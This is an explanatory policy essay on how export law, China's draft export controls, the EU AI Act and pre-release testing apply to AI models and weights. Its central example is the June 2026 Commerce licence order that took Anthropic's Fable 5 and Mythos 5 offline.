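In the early 1990s, US export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad in 1991, customs officials investigated him for about three years, and prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A trial court and then a panel of appeal judges held that source code was speech and that the licensing system restrained it unlawfully. The panel objected partly to the lack of firm deadlines and court review. The appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The Supreme Court never issued a final ruling, but in January 2000 the government changed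 its rules to let people post encryption source code online after notifying officials.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, as source code is, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Nobody reads a model's billions of weights the way programmers read source code to learn how a program works, although researchers do study weights with software.

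The other precedent concerns hacking tools. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software". They were mainly worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply this in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licences to discuss flaws with colleagues abroad, and the department dropped the proposal. In 2017 the members added exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, and narrower US rules took effect in 2022. The Wassenaar rules also exempt software in the public domain, so they cover a company's private spyware but not a free attack framework on GitHub.

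### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review for advanced AI models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one developer.

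At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted forms of one model. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

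Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. BIS had regularly used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

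The dispute began when an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. The government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge between the two accounts.

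Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, when Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He didn't mention Fable. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable began to return on 1 July, but Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions for the time being.

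The letter was fast, which would matter if a model gave attackers a working weapon. But nationality was a poor test of danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a Canadian hospital lost access. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship. This would let it apply a future order more narrowly, but it could also hold more personal data.

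### Whether using a hosted model from abroad is an export

Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to do this. Under one reading, an export requires something to leave the country or reach a foreigner, and a hosted model does neither because the user gets answers but never receives the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, cites three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that say remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

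Commerce also cited a section of the regulations covering exports that might help military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. That section doesn't obviously justify a ban that included a law firm's software supplier in Canada.

The other reading starts from the purpose of export controls. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case that the controls have always covered intangible technology and that an advanced model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist for. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Rozenshtein adds that the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. If a model writes an attack program for a user abroad, the program leaves the country and might count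 as such information.

This argument about outputs is the government's best one, but it supports a narrower restriction than the one the government imposed. Some outputs, such as a graph of battery capacity, contain nothing that helps with a cyberattack. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. Harvard Law Review also notes that the letter targeted the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled outputs.

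Commerce could argue that a model's answers are a controlled release because users can copy its abilities by collecting enough of them, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

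Unpublished weights are a much clearer case because they are the technology itself. A control on them would affect few ordinary users but would apply to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court had less reason to settle the question. The government could use the same kind of letter again, and other providers have to plan for that.

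### Chips and rented computing power

Computing power is a good fit for Khawam's view that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

US rules have barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips since the early 2020s, but those companies could apparently still rent time on them legally in countries such as Malaysia. BIS closed this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre anywhere that uses the controlled chips now needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also began requiring licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

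National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports BIS's claim that its rules had implicitly banned such rentals since 2023. WilmerHale calls the rule a significant exception to BIS's earlier advice that providing computing power was not subject to export law. The rule limits what owners may do with chips after buying them, so it doesn't settle whether sending a prompt to Claude from abroad is an export.

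The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded. It also applies based on where a customer's company is based, not what the customer does. A supplier would need a licence to provide a Chinese battery company with computing for a large training run, but could rent a few processors to a criminal in France without one.

Researchers also disagree about how well the chip controls have worked. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic argued that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without US chips, but that Chinese companies can partly evade the controls through distillation, which takes less computing power than ordinary training. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) replies that the gap between US and Chinese models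 narrowed during three years of increasingly strict controls. This shows that the controls haven't kept Chinese open-weight models more than several months behind, but not that they failed, since the gap might have narrowed even faster without them.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

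Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the US government had not banned the models or put the companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to deal with. US policy was moving towards supporting American open-weight models and banning government purchases of Chinese ones, while Anthropic made it technically harder to distil Claude. In early November, Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, still treated a ban as hypothetical and asked whether anyone could implement one.

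These measures differ more than the public debate suggested. An Entity List entry restricts what Americans can supply to a company such as Moonshot, but it wouldn't by itself stop them from downloading the company's model. A purchasing ban keeps the model out of government offices, where spying is a particular worry, but leaves private companies free to use it.

A ban on American companies using Chinese models would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis for roughly 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review. If a French company built a model from Qwen, officials would have to decide whether an American hospital could use it. The hospital might not know where the weights came from. Such a ban could reduce the risk that companies use a model with hidden flaws, but it would not stop attackers from using Chinese models.

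China may restrict its models first. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. The draft covers models that meet certain criteria, such as using more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, having more than two trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the size threshold.

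Companies have had to register exports of these technologies since the day of the announcement, even though the controls were open for comment until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says the ministries had never before introduced interim registration alongside a draft list. Registration applies when a company sells or licenses a technology abroad, or comes under foreign control. An open-weight release could count as licensing abroad, because it gives foreigners permission to use the model, but the ministries haven't fully settled what exporting a model means.

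The Chinese draft would control the transfer of advanced weights but let foreigners use many models through websites and APIs, whereas the US government exempts published weights and has tried to control remote use. If China adopts the draft and applies it to open releases, the rules could slow the spread of new open-weight models more than any American proposal, though Kimi K3 and its predecessors would remain available.

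### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including foreign developers. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep the technical documentation or inform other companies, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, it must publish the weights and basic information about the model's design and use, and the licence must let people use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify.

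The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Researchers often estimate this number by multiplying the parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 100 billion such parameters and 17 trillion tokens would be just over the line:

6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

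The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

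The European Commission can evaluate the model, order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that hosts the model can obey a withdrawal order by switching it off, but one that has published the weights can only take down its own page and ask other sites to remove their copies.

European authorities can still act against a company that puts a downloaded copy in a product or sells access to it. Someone who modifies a model may also become responsible for the new version, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. People can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that. The Act mostly doesn't cover an individual who uses the modified model privately, and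 the police would have to deal with any crime under ordinary criminal law.

| Law | Use of a hosted model | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| US export law | Disputed; Commerce required a licence for two models in June 2026 | Published weights are generally exempt; Commerce can try to control unpublished ones by letter |
| China's draft export rules | Many services are exempt | Restricts transfers of advanced models abroad; unclear how far this covers open releases |
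| EU AI Act | The provider has duties and must obey a withdrawal order | Fewer duties for open-source models, but no exemption for systemic risk; existing copies remain |

### Testing every capable model before release

With a testing law, lawmakers could avoid deciding in advance whether open or hosted models are more dangerous. In its July statement, Anthropic supported mandatory tests for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). The tests would apply to every sufficiently capable model but not to less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

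The same test would, and should, be harder for an open-weight model to pass. Testers can judge a hosted model with its filters on, because the provider controls those filters. They have to judge an open-weight model after trying to remove its safeguards and training it further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They also have to allow for better scaffolds and tools that may appear later, because the developer can't recall published weights.

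The developer could run the tests itself, as the EU requires. It knows the model best but loses money if the model fails them. In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering a public AI service, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that over 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. They take this as evidence that review before release is compatible with rapid progress. But Chinese regulators also use the process to control political content, so the number of registered models doesn't show how carefully anyone tested them for dangerous abilities. The rule applies to public services, which is different from posting model weights.

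Government institutes are more independent. The British and American ones have already tested Kimi K3, and they can use secret information about real attacks. But a government can favour some companies over others. When Commerce restricted Fable, Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over another matter, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days earlier for the government to have the power to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. An independent tester, published standards, a deadline and a right to appeal would provide some of that protection, and would also answer the judges' objections in Bernstein's case.

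A law also needs a threshold for deciding which models to test. Training computation is easy to state, and the developer knows it before release. But distillation can produce a strong model with less computation, and a small model trained on biological data might be dangerous with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. China's top-ten criterion always selects ten models, even if none is dangerous, and would miss a dangerous model ranked eleventh. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but finding out whether a model has them requires testing it. The most workable rule would probably use training computation or general test scores to select models for a short screening, add specialised models of any size, and require long tests only for models that the screening flags.

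A single country's testing law can't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing weights. Suppose an American open-weight model fails its test in January and the developer withholds it. If a developer in a country without such a law publishes an equally capable model in May, the test has given defenders four more months to prepare. If the foreign model also comes out in January, defenders gain almost no time, and the American developer loses its customers by withholding its model.

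Countries with testing laws could still require companies to test any untested model before hosting it, and could bar businesses from selling products built on an untested model. Their own institutes could also test a foreign model as soon as it became available. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 on its servers for 11 days before publishing the weights, which gave outsiders a short time to warn defenders but no power to stop the release.

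Amodei thinks that a testing system would have to include China, and that limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because an outbreak would threaten China too. China's draft export controls suggest that its government is willing to restrict some models, though it has often used the same export control list to gain economic leverage over other countries. Cooperation on models' hacking abilities looks less likely, because the US and Chinese governments spy on each other's computers and neither has an obvious reason to show the other what its best models can do.
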